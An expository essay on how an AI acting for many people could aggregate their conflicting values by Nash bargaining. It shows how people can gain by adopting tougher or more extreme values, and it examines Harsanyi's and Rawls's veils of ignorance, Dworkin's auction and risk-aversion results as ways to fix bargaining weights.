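# Fixing bargaining weights for AI value aggregation behind a veil of ignorance

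## Why an AI that bargains for many people can reward extreme values

Value aggregation is the task of turning the values of many people into one basis for an AI's decisions. It comes up whenever an AI acts for a group whose members disagree, whether a household, a country or everyone alive. One way to settle the disagreement is a bargain, in which the AI finds and carries out an agreement that each person, or a delegate representing them, would prefer to no agreement. Under some bargaining rules, however, a person can do better by coming to hold more extreme values. A possible remedy is to set the terms of the bargain from behind a veil of ignorance, without considering what any particular person values.

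*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks quickly as more people are included, until only abstractions such as fairness or welfare remain, which are too coarse to guide an AI. On this view, alignment has to be a negotiation among people whose values conflict. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out that different ways of aggregating values will plausibly favour different people, so the rule for the negotiation matters.

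The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004), meant for an AI far more capable than any person. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wishes agree. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%, so CEV is not a majority vote. Strong emotion and a settled philosophy both give a wish more weight, so even this first sketch gives more say to people who care intensely.

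CEV needs a way to trade off wishes that never converge, and one candidate is a parliamentary model. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed it in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In their outline, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote. A small delegation can still win on the issue most important to its theory by conceding others. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* applies the idea to CEV, where a minority that strongly opposes animal cruelty should not need to seize control of the AI to prevent it. In a note added to that page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted that one natural starting point for the negotiation would give enormous power to people who want others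 to suffer.

Language models can already run smaller versions of this kind of bargaining. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) prompts a model to list everyone involved in a situation and the possible actions, then simulate a negotiation by asking what each person would consent to.

### The terms of a bargain

Here, a person's values are the things they want for their own sake. A utility function represents those values by giving each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The numbers are chosen so that the person ranks gambles by their average utility. They have no natural unit or zero, so doubling them all or adding 7 to each still represents the same values. The value profile is the list of everyone's actual values.

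The fallback is what happens, or what the AI assumes would happen, if the parties reach no agreement. A person's weight is the number that sets how much they count. The usual rule for combining these is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option *x* that maximises

(u₁(x) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^wₙ

where uᵢ is person i's utility function, dᵢ is the utility that person i gets from the fallback, and wᵢ is person i's weight. Only options that leave everyone at or above their fallback are eligible. Each bracket is one person's gain over the fallback, and since a single zero makes the whole product zero, the rule leaves nobody without a gain if it can avoid doing so. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) takes the equal-weight version as the benchmark for AI systems that propose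 divisions between people. It also cites a result that rational bargainers who trade offers back and forth converge on the same answer.

Some rules also need a scale factor, which converts one person's utility into units comparable with another's. A rule that adds up everyone's utility needs scale factors to set how much of Ann's utility equals one unit of Ben's. The Nash rule can work without them, because if all of Ann's utilities become ten times larger, including her utility for the fallback, the product grows by the same factor for every option and the winner stays the same.

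Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 units of some good to divide, and each has linear utility, meaning that one more unit is worth the same to them however many they already have. With equal weights, and with both getting nothing if talks fail, the rule maximises x(100 − x), where x is Ann's share, so each gets 50. Now let Ben have 40 units to fall back on. The rule maximises x(60 − x), which gives Ann 30 and Ben 70, because Ben keeps the equivalent of his 40 and they split the other 60 evenly. If instead both fallbacks are zero and Ann has weight 2 against Ben's 1, the rule maximises x²(100 − x), and Ann gets about 67 to Ben's 33. According to one of the comments under *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, the exponent has the same effect as sending extra delegates, so Ann with weight 2 does as well as she would with two identical delegates.

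### Coming to hold different values

So far Ann's and Ben's values have not changed. In the earlier case with equal weights and nothing for either if talks fail, the rule split the units evenly. Now suppose Ben comes to feel that a deal giving him fewer than 40 units would be worse than no deal, perhaps because a small share now seems insulting. He would still get no units if talks failed, but his utility for that outcome now equals his utility for 40 units. His d therefore rises from 0 to 40, and the rule gives him 70 units, a gain of 20 by his original values, under which only units mattered.

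In general, write F(u) for the outcome that the rule picks when the value profile is u, and F(v, u₋ᵢ) for the outcome when person i holds values v and everyone else is unchanged. The gain from adopting values v is then

uᵢ(F(v, u₋ᵢ)) − uᵢ(F(u)).

Both terms use uᵢ, the original utility function. The rule gives person i an incentive to adopt v whenever the difference is positive. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, use the first term as the payoff in a game where players choose their preferences. They distinguish welfare judged by the original preferences ("wealth") from welfare judged by the preferences people hold while bargaining ("happiness"), and find that the best institution by one measure is often not the best by the other. The original preferences are the right measure of whether a rule creates an incentive, because whoever decides on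 the change (Ben himself, or his parents) decides with the values they have beforehand.

A larger group does not reduce the gain. Ten people with zero fallbacks who share 100 units get 10 each. If one of them comes to value no deal at 40 units, that person gets 46 and the other nine get 6 each. This happens because anyone in a Nash bargain can block the agreement.

None of this involves lying. Economists have known since around 1980 that people can profit by misreporting their preferences to a Nash bargain. *Learning to Like What You Have* (Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler, 2003) cites that work and distinguishes its own case, in which people act on preferences they really have. An AI that could read minds accurately would catch a liar, but in Ben's mind it would find exactly the values he bargains with.

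An AI that accurately reads people's commitments may help a tough bargainer. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, studied the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it. Evolution eliminates tough responders in this game as long as the proposer cannot directly observe their commitment to reject low offers. An AI that sees every commitment would remove that condition, so tough responders might survive.

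The underlying logic predates these models. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can doubt a mere statement, so the buyer does better to place an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, and a seller who can see this must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller can get around this by paying the third party to release the buyer. If Ben's values have really changed, there is no third party to pay, so changed values seem to be a firmer commitment than a bet.

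People could come to hold such values in several ways. Someone might cultivate them deliberately by choosing what company to keep and what arguments to hear. Parents could raise their children to find some compromise unthinkable, and a movement could do the same to its members. Schelling's union officials do something close to this when they stir up the membership before a wage negotiation, until the officials themselves could not accept less than $2 even if they wanted to. Such values could also spread by selection, without anyone intending it, if people who hold them do better and others copy them.

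### How far the evidence on toughness carries over

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, modelled this sort of selection. In their model, people meet at random to bargain, each can see how tough the other is, and the dispositions that earn higher actual payoffs become more common. Under an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

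With Talley they worked through a case with numbers. A seller and a buyer each have a private valuation of some good, anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and they trade by sealed bids. A tough seller feels that the good is worth more to her than it really is, and a tough buyer feels that it is worth less to him. A bias of 1/10 on each side is the equilibrium, the point at which neither would profit by being tougher or softer. The payoff formula of Heifetz and colleagues gives these expected gains, judged by the original valuations, with the seller's figure first:

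| | Buyer unbiased | Buyer tough (1/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller unbiased | 0.070, 0.070 | 0.051, 0.074 |
| Seller tough (1/10) | 0.074, 0.051 | 0.054, 0.054 |

Each side does better by being tough, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had been tough. This is a Prisoners' Dilemma. When both are tough, the combined gains fall from 9/64 (about 0.141) to 27/250 (0.108), and the chance of a trade falls from 28% to 18%.

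The losses in that model come from trades that fail when neither side knows the other's valuation, and an AI that knew both valuations might avoid those losses. If Ann and Ben both come to regard no deal as equal to 40 units, the AI still splits the good 50/50, so neither gains or loses. But each still has a reason to value no deal slightly more than the other does. If both come to value it at 60 units, no division of 100 units can give each of them at least 60, and both get nothing.

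The incentive does not depend on sealed bids. Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler assumed a Nash bargain. In their model, each trader owns one good and swaps part of it for part of the other trader's, and some traders have an extra liking for whatever they own. This liking distorts the terms on which they are willing to trade, which leaves them somewhat worse off, but it also moves the fallback in their favour. Huck and colleagues show that people with some such liking never die out, and they expect the same result under any other bargaining rule that depends strongly enough on the fallback.

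Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain why results like this are so common. A distorted preference affects a player directly, through the player's own choices, and indirectly, through others' responses. For a small distortion, the direct loss is negligible because the player was already choosing the best action and moves only slightly away from it, but the indirect effect may not be negligible. A companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), finds that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some distortion benefits the player. It adds that undistorted preferences need not prevail even when others observe preferences imperfectly.

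There are two reasons for caution in applying this to an AI. First, selection takes many rounds, and an AI that reads everyone's values once and then acts provides only one. For a single bargain, these models show that the reward exists, but whether anyone gets it depends on people (or movements, or parents) acting ahead of time. An AI that settles disputes every day is closer to the models. Second, and only for CEV, the AI would count only the desires that people would want it to count. If Ben would be ashamed of his new pride after thinking it over, extrapolation might remove it and the 20 units with it. That filter probably works better on a pose someone adopted last year than on convictions they grew up with and would still endorse on reflection.

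### What a veil would have to fix

The proposal is to set each person's weight and fallback before looking at anyone's values, and then to read those values and compute the bargain. Ben cannot raise his weight by changing his values if the weight doesn't depend on them. No published work seems to state and test the proposal in this form. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* made a similar suggestion, that delegates should negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, but this would hide the agenda and not the values. The arguments for and against the proposal therefore have to come from bargaining theory, social choice, political philosophy and posts on alignment forums. Some of the steps, including the arithmetic about Ben's change of values, are inferences from that literature and not published results.

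Ignorance about the settings does not keep values out of the bargain itself, since the AI must still read them to know what counts as a gain for anyone. Ben's 20 units already show the difficulty. He and Ann had equal weights, and both got nothing if talks failed. A chooser who knew nothing about either of them could have picked exactly those settings, and he profited anyway. Whether the proposal works therefore depends on details, and it also depends on how much the veil hides, a point on which its two best-known theorists, John Harsanyi and John Rawls, differed. A full version would have to settle at least the following:

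- The weight of each person, and whether a chooser who knows nothing about people's values could have grounds for any weights but equal ones.
- The scale, if the rule needs one. Scale factors have to come from somewhere, and most of the obvious sources are facts about what people value.
- The fallback, and in particular whether the chooser fixes only an event (say, that nobody gets anything, or that a lottery picks one person to have their favourite outcome) or also fixes how much utility each person counts as getting from it. Ben's gain came entirely from the second of these.
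- Which preferences count. Some people's values include wishes about how others fare, and a few sincerely want others to fare badly.
- The date on which all this becomes final. It has to come before the AI reads anyone's values, and something has to stop people from reopening the terms once they can see who lost by them.

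## What Harsanyi's and Rawls's veils of ignorance would fix

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each imagined a person choosing rules for a group without knowing certain facts, and so unable to use them to favour anyone. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone values but not which person they are, while Rawls's chooser knows neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls Harsanyi's veil "thin" and Rawls's "thick". For an AI that has to set weights, this difference probably matters more than anything else the two disagreed about.

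### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi introduced his version in 1953 and developed it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) and in a book of 1977. His observer compares ways of arranging society and expects to live under whichever one they pick, with the same chance of turning out to be any of its n members. Turning out to be Ben means having Ben's tastes as well as his income (apart from antisocial tastes, which Harsanyi left out). A rational observer picks the arrangement x with the highest expected utility, which is

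(1/n)u₁(x) + (1/n)u₂(x) + … + (1/n)uₙ(x).

This is the average utility of the members, so the impartial choice is whatever makes the average highest.

The formula fixes the probability of being each person at 1/n, whatever that person comes to value. But the observer still needs a scale factor for each person before adding up the utilities. The 1955 paper also contains a theorem that derives a sum from different assumptions. If the members and the group all rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights.

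Harsanyi thought that people could make the conversion, at least roughly. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) starts with the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, which most people would give to whichever friend would enjoy it most. To do the same for a whole society, Harsanyi writes a person's utility as V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ). Aᵢ is person i's resources, and Rᵢ lists the psychological traits that explain why i's tastes differ from other people's. Those traits come from genes, education and experience. V represents the psychological laws that turn resources and traits into utility, and it is the same for everyone. Nobody knows its true form, so each observer works with an estimate.

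Because V is the same for everyone, the method is impartial between Ann and Ben, but Ben's traits are still one of its inputs. If years of practice change Rᵢ so that Ben gets more out of every unit, maximizing the sum will give him more units. In the concert example, a friend could get the ticket by training himself to love Mozart.

Harsanyi worried about a different problem, that an outsider may be unable to tell whether the admirers of some esoteric form of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He allowed that the comparison might be impossible in such cases, but thought few public decisions depended on them. An AI that could read minds might settle whether the enjoyment is real, but it would still reward a sincere enthusiast.

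### Rawls's original position

Rawls (1958) objected to bargains of this kind in *Justice as Fairness*, before he had a full theory of the veil. He discussed a puzzle that the philosopher Richard Braithwaite had published in 1955, in which Matthew, who plays the trumpet, and Luke, who plays the piano, have to divide the evenings between them. Matthew would rather both played at once than that neither did, whereas Luke would prefer silence. Luke therefore has more to lose if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's calculation gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17. If their feelings about noise were reversed, Luke would have the advantage.

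Rawls then considered a more extreme case, in which Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke, a violinist, plays. Braithwaite's analysis would imply that it is fair for Matthew to play whenever he likes. Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness."

The case is similar to Ben's. Matthew's nine extra evenings come entirely from how he feels about noise, so if Luke learned to prefer noise to silence, deadlock would be less bad for him and his share should rise. Rawls (1999) concludes in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, that no theory of bargaining can explain fairness if it takes people's preferences as given. He argues that such theories lack a morally acceptable starting point, and adds that the economist Amartya Sen had found the Nash solution defective in a similar way.

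Rawls's remedy in 1958 was to have people who knew their own situation commit in advance to principles that would also bind them later, in circumstances they could not foresee. In *A Theory of Justice* he added the thick veil of ignorance. The parties in what he called the original position choose principles for the main institutions of their society. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, generation, attitude to risk or what they want out of life.

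This leaves the parties with nothing to bargain over. A party could threaten to hold out for better terms, but he would not know which terms were better for him. Since nothing distinguishes the parties, the same arguments convince them all, so Rawls could treat their agreement as one person's choice.

Rawls saw that the parties behind his veil know they are all alive at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations. He had to add assumptions to prevent this. Even a thick veil therefore lets people exploit whatever they know they have in common.

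People who do not know what they want still need a way to compare principles. Rawls held that they would try to get more primary goods, the things that help with almost any plan of life: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Some people might turn out to want less money, perhaps for religious reasons, but nobody would force them to take it.

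The parties begin with an equal division, since nobody has grounds to expect more than an equal share or reason to accept less. They then allow inequalities of income and wealth that make everyone better off, including whoever has least. Equal basic liberties take priority, and nobody may trade them for money.

Rawls connected this result with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. His own illustration has three possible decisions and three circumstances, with gains and losses in hundreds of dollars:

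| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | 4.3 | −7 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | 4.3 | −8 |
| Decision 3 | −5 | 6 | 8 | 3.0 | −5 |

Someone who treated the circumstances as equally likely and cared only about the average gain would take decision 1 or 2. Someone following maximin would take decision 3. Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule, but he thought it suited the original position because the parties have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains beyond a decent minimum, and might otherwise end up with a life they could not accept.

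Harsanyi objected in a 1975 reply that maximin would require someone to turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. He thought a rational chooser with no information should treat every position as equally likely. Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational choice and the original position*, show that Rawls later moved away from maximin.

Harsanyi and Rawls may disagree less than they seem to. Rawls noted that if everyone behind the veil is very averse to risk, and their utilities reflect this, then maximising average utility gives results much like his own, at least for economic benefits. It is harder to resolve their disagreement about whether to measure utility, as Harsanyi did, or primary goods, as Rawls did.

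### Which numbers still depend on values

A rule for choosing behind a veil can need three numbers for each person: the probability of being that person, a zero point for their utility, and a scale. Harsanyi's average needs the probabilities and the scale but not the zero points, because changing a zero point shifts every option's average by the same amount. Maximin, which chooses the option whose lowest utility is highest, needs the zero points and the scale but not the probabilities. Harsanyi similarly says that utilitarians must compare differences in utility, while maximin requires comparing levels.

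The Nash bargain needs only a probability, which serves as the weight, and a zero point, which is the person's utility for the fallback. For anyone who wants to set the terms without looking at values, a large part of its appeal is that it doesn't need a scale, which is the hardest of the three numbers to find that way.

Each kind of dependence on the scale causes a different failure. Writers on alignment forums illustrate this with two characters from *Sesame Street*. Cookie Monster gets so much utility from every cookie that a rule that maximises total utility gives him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and no possible world raises his utility more than slightly, so a rule that tries to raise the lowest utility spends nearly everything on him.

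Milder versions of both can arise between Ann and Ben. Suppose again that they have 100 units to divide, but that each gets utility equal to the square root of their share, so that every extra unit matters a little less. Ben's character then changes, and any given share brings him either twice as much utility as before or half as much. Ben receives:

| Ben's utility from a given share | Highest total utility | Highest minimum utility | Equal shares |
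|---|---|---|---|
| The same as Ann's | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Twice Ann's | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Half Ann's | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Ben gains 30 units by becoming more intense under a rule of maximising the total, or by becoming harder to please under a rule of raising the minimum. He would have been glad of those units before he changed.

The last column uses the simplest possible index of resources, a count of units that leaves out utility, so Ben's share stays at 50. Rawls's version of maximin works this way. Richard Arneson explains in *Rawls responsibility and distributive justice* that Rawls applied it to people's holdings of primary goods other than the basic liberties, and treated income and wealth as a rough stand-in for those holdings. Income does not reflect Oscar's misery or Cookie Monster's delight, so if both have average incomes, Rawls's principle gives neither of them anything extra.

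This protection has a drawback, because an index that leaves out utility also leaves out need. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1973 that a person with haemophilia might need expensive treatment just to be as well off as others on the same income. He also pointed out that with several primary goods, somebody has to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of another. If that decision depends on what people want, their values affect their shares again.

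An AI acting for a whole society would also face disputes that are not mainly about who gets which resources, such as whether to allow factory farming. Equal shares of income would not settle these disputes.

### Why a thick veil is needed, and why it is not enough

The two veils differ in what they allow a weight to depend on. Behind a thin veil, the chooser sees the value profile u and calculates Ben's scale factor from it, so the factor is a function, aᵢ(u), that can change when Ben's values do. Standard rules for putting everyone's utilities on the same scale also have this property, since they take the utilities as input. Behind a thick veil, the chooser doesn't see u, so any number they choose for Ben is a constant.

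But the thick veil produces constants only if the chooser has to name numbers. Rawls's parties choose principles, and they could adopt "maximise average utility" without knowing anybody's utility. Harsanyi thought they should adopt this principle. Once the veil lifted, the scale factors would depend on people's values, just as they do behind a thin veil.

Rawls avoids this outcome because, besides making the parties ignorant, he has them judge principles by primary goods and reject probabilities based only on lack of information. Using a thick veil to set an AI's weights would require a similar restriction. The simplest is to require the chooser to write down numbers rather than a formula that takes values as its input. This is an inference from the two theories, since neither Harsanyi nor Rawls was trying to set the terms of a bargain for an AI.

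Rawls wanted a thick veil so that the principles chosen behind it could be used to criticise existing society, including the desires it produces. This reason had little to do with people cultivating values for gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of racist preferences that develop under segregation. A chooser behind a thin veil who gives equal consideration to every desire has to count these too, so the injustice that produced them influences the rules that ought to correct it. The same reasoning seems to apply to values that a movement instils in its members before an AI reads those values.

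Utilitarians usually object that justice consists in promoting people's welfare, which nobody can do without knowing what people want. This is a serious objection to a thick veil over the whole decision. It has less force if the veil covers only the weights and fallbacks, because the AI would still read everyone's values before looking for an agreement.

Other critics, including Sen, doubt that people who know so little about themselves would settle on any one set of principles. That problem also seems smaller for weights, because giving everyone the same weight is an obvious starting point for a chooser who cannot tell people apart.

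### Expensive tastes

The closest philosophical precedent for refusing to give people more because their values take more resources to satisfy is the debate about expensive tastes. Rawls's *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982) rejects the idea that all rational people share a single good that society should maximise. It compares a person who is content with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls argued that both should get the same share of primary goods. People can adjust their aims to what they can expect to receive, so he thought it fair to hold them responsible for their ends.

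In *Expensive Tastes and Utility Monsters*, Studebaker reads Rawls as claiming that people freely chose their tastes at some point, and disputes this. The objection has some force, but Rawls relied at least as much on people's ability to revise their aims in future as on any past choice.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's two-part article *What Is Equality?* (1981) argues against compensating people for expensive tastes. Dworkin imagined a society in which everyone has equal welfare until one member, Louis, deliberately cultivates refined and expensive tastes. Louis is now less satisfied than everyone else, so a rule of equal welfare would have to take resources from them and give him more. Dworkin thought this unfair because Louis, though entitled to choose an expensive life, must pay for it out of his own equal share of resources.

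Dworkin used an imaginary auction to define an equal share. Survivors of a shipwreck reach an uninhabited island, and each receives the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer puts everything on the island up for sale and adjusts the prices until every lot sells and nobody wants to bid differently. Nobody then prefers another person's bundle to their own, because they could have bought that bundle with the same number of shells.

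Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 shells each, and the island has 100 loaves and 10 bottles of wine. If each spends half their shells on each good, they get 50 loaves and 5 bottles apiece. Now suppose Ben becomes devoted to wine and spends all his shells on it. The price of wine rises and the price of bread falls. Ben gets about 6.7 bottles and no bread, while Ann gets all 100 loaves and 3.3 bottles. Ben's new taste makes Ann better off, if she values the two goods in the way her spending suggests, and makes Ben worse off, judged by his original tastes.

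The clamshells resemble weights fixed behind a thick veil. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells whatever they want, and their values affect only how they spend them. This protection is incomplete because when there are few bidders, each person's tastes affect the prices, and a person can still gain from some changes of taste.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that Dworkin was wrong to treat disadvantages in resources differently from disadvantages in tastes. Cohen thought that for both kinds, what matters is whether people could have avoided the disadvantage. In his example, Paul loves photography, which is expensive, and Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, so Fred can easily afford his hobby and Paul cannot. Cohen thought that Paul had a claim to compensation if he could not help loving photography and could not have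 learned to enjoy fishing.

Dworkin answered that most people identify with their tastes and do not regard them as misfortunes, though he was willing to treat a craving someone wishes they did not have as a kind of handicap. Cohen later replied that Paul's bad luck is that photography happens to be expensive, not that he loves it.

Cohen's view is appealing but difficult to combine with a veil meant to remove incentives. To apply it, an AI would have to find out what each person values and how they came to value it, then adjust their share accordingly, so shares would again depend on values.

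Finding out who chose their values would not solve the problem either. A child whose parents taught her that every compromise is shameful did not choose that conviction, so Cohen's principle seems to favour giving her more. But her parents may have taught her this to get her more. Dworkin's rule does not reward the parents, but it leaves the child uncompensated for an upbringing she never asked for. It is hard to see how a rule could compensate her fully without also giving parents like hers a reason to teach this.

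### Binmore's bargain behind the veil

Rawls said that his parties had no basis for bargaining. The economist Ken Binmore modelled bargaining behind the veil in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) and in *Natural Justice* (2005). In his model, two people called Adam and Eve negotiate without knowing which of them will occupy which role once the veil lifts. They share a standard, learned from their culture, for comparing what the two roles are worth. Binmore found that the result depends on whether the agreement can be enforced afterwards.

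Suppose one arrangement is worth 90 to whoever turns out to be Ann and 20 to whoever turns out to be Ben, and another is worth 50 to each. If the agreement is binding, both parties prefer the unequal arrangement, because with an equal chance of either role it is worth 55 on average. This is Harsanyi's utilitarian answer. If nothing binds them, the person who ends up with 20 will ask to go back behind the veil and draw again. Only the equal arrangement survives, since neither party would expect to do better from a new draw. Binmore's result is therefore egalitarian, and closer to Rawls's, when there is no outside enforcement. Rawls had a related concern, the "strains of commitment", that people might be unable to keep some agreements.

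Binmore's veil is thin, since Adam and Eve know what each role involves and what its occupant wants. Their standard for comparing utilities serves as a scale, but Binmore did not think it would stay fixed. He argued that, over time, people adopt whatever standard serves them best in negotiations of this kind. The standard changes until the utilitarian and egalitarian answers both match the Nash bargain that Adam and Eve would have struck without a veil, each knowing their own role and bargaining power. By then, appeals to fairness no longer change who gets what. An AI that learned from existing customs how to compare people's utilities could therefore be learning who had the stronger bargaining position when those customs formed.

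## Equal weights: which gains they stop and which they leave

To see what equal weights achieve on their own, suppose the fallback is a fixed event, such as nobody getting any of the good. Suppose also, for now, that Ben's feeling about having no deal stays the same, since his earlier gain of 20 units came from a change in that feeling.

With equal weights, Ben gains nothing by caring more about everything, because multiplying all his utilities by the same number leaves the Nash rule's choice unchanged. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and is negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1 on European goods. The Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2, and still does if every concession becomes worth twice as much to the EU. After that change, a rule that equalises the two sides'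 gains would raise the tariff to 2/3, which is worse for the EU, and a rule that maximises the total gain would set it at 0.

This property, known as scale invariance, is one of the four axioms from which Nash derived his rule. Another is symmetry, which requires equal treatment of people in equivalent positions. Kıbrıs notes that without symmetry, the other three axioms allow any fixed set of weights. Bargaining theory therefore doesn't determine the weights, and a veil of ignorance is one way to choose them.

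Fixed weights also stop a group from gaining influence through how it is divided. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the weighted Nash rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, weighting each theory by its probability. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its weight makes no difference, because x^α times x^β is x^(α+β). Similarly, a movement of a thousand people has the same total weight whether the AI treats it as one delegation or as twenty. The movement can still gain weight by raising more children, and a veil over values does not prevent this.

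### The shape of a utility function

Ben can still gain by changing how his utility varies with his share. Suppose he and Ann have one unit of a good to divide, and both get nothing if talks fail. If Ben's share is y, Ann's utility is her share, 1 − y, and Ben's is yᵃ, where a is a positive number that describes his attitude to risk. If a is below 1, he is risk-averse and prefers getting half for certain to a 50% chance of getting everything, and if a is above 1, he prefers the gamble. At a = 9 he is something like a fanatic, because half of the good gives him only about a five-hundredth of the utility of having it all.

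With equal weights, the rule maximises (1 − y)yᵃ. Setting the derivative to zero gives a(1 − y) = y, so Ben's share is

y = a/(1 + a).

Ben gets a third at a = 0.5, half at a = 1 and nine tenths at a = 9. His part of the product is y^(aw), where w is his weight, so raising a from 1 to 9 helps him as much as multiplying his weight by nine. A veil can fix w but not a, because a is part of what Ben values.

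The incentive does not weaken in a larger group. If ten people share the good and nine of them have linear utility, a tenth with a = 0.5 gets about 5.3% of it. Becoming risk-neutral would raise that share to 10%, nearly double.

These figures assume the AI must choose a definite division. If it can also offer lotteries, the fanatic loses his advantage. At a = 9, both Ann and Ben would rather toss a coin for the whole unit than split it 10/90. Ann's expected utility rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and Ben's rises from 0.39 to 0.5. The coin toss is also the option with the highest product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a general version of this result. When two parties disagree about two options, and the fallback is as bad for each party as their less preferred option, the Nash solution is a lottery in which each party's chance of getting their preferred option equals their weight.

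Lotteries protect Ann against any shape that Ben's utility might take. Let gᵢ* be person i's gain under the equal-weight Nash solution, and gᵢ their gain under some other eligible agreement. The AI could move slightly towards the other agreement by giving it a small probability. This would change the logarithm of the product at a rate of

(g₁/g₁* − 1) + … + (gₙ/gₙ* − 1),

which cannot be positive if the product is already at its maximum. The ratios gᵢ/gᵢ* therefore add up to at most n, and no single ratio can exceed n. Taking the other agreement to be the one Ann likes best, it follows that she gets at least 1/n of the largest gain that any eligible agreement could give her. With two people and one unit, Ann gets at least half on average, so Ben gets at most half.

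Under equal weights, the remaining gain goes to the risk-averse. The table shows what each result is worth under Ben's original values, assuming he starts with a = 0.5. Under those values, a third of the good is worth √(1/3), or 0.58.

| Ben's new a | Share without lotteries | Worth to original Ben | Outcome with lotteries | Worth to original Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 1/3 | 0.58 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
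| Just under 1 | about 1/2 | 0.71 | about 1/2 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 0.95 | Even chance of everything | 0.50 |

Without lotteries, Ben does better the more fanatical he becomes. With lotteries, he does best by becoming risk-neutral but not fanatical, because fanaticism would get him a gamble that his original self would have liked less than the one-third share he started with. The limit of one half on Ben's share depends on Ann being risk-neutral. If she has square-root utility and Ben's is linear, he gets two thirds.

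### Published results on risk and misrepresentation

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved a general version of this result in 1981. When two people bargain under the Nash rule over riskless outcomes, replacing one of them with someone who ranks the outcomes the same way but is more risk-averse always benefits the other bargainer.

The assumption about risk matters. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) examines agreements that are themselves gambles and might leave someone worse off than no deal. A more risk-averse person needs better terms to accept such a gamble, so caution can be an advantage. Many of the decisions an AI would make for a society are risky in this sense, so it may be hard to tell in advance whether a movement would gain by making its members more or less risk-averse.

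Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that how tough a bargainer someone is depends on the percentage by which their utility rises when their share rises by 1%, measured at the agreement the rule would otherwise choose. In the example above, this percentage is a. They also show that a person can be more averse than another to every gamble among reasonably good outcomes and still get better terms from every opponent, because the gambles that matter are those that might end in a breakdown of talks or something nearly as bad. An AI that tried to correct for risk aversion by observing how someone handles everyday risks could therefore miss the attitude to risk that gets them better terms.

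Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied what happens when everyone can distort their preferences at once. They assumed that people's ranking of outcomes is public but their attitude to risk is private. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, summarises the result: under the Nash rule, each person does best to declare the least risk-averse utility function that fits their ranking, whatever anyone else declares. If there is a single good to divide, everyone claims to be risk-neutral and gets an equal share. This outcome depends on nobody being allowed to claim to enjoy risk. Without that restriction, and without lotteries, Ben would have a reason to claim a = 9, and Ann would have a reason to claim more.

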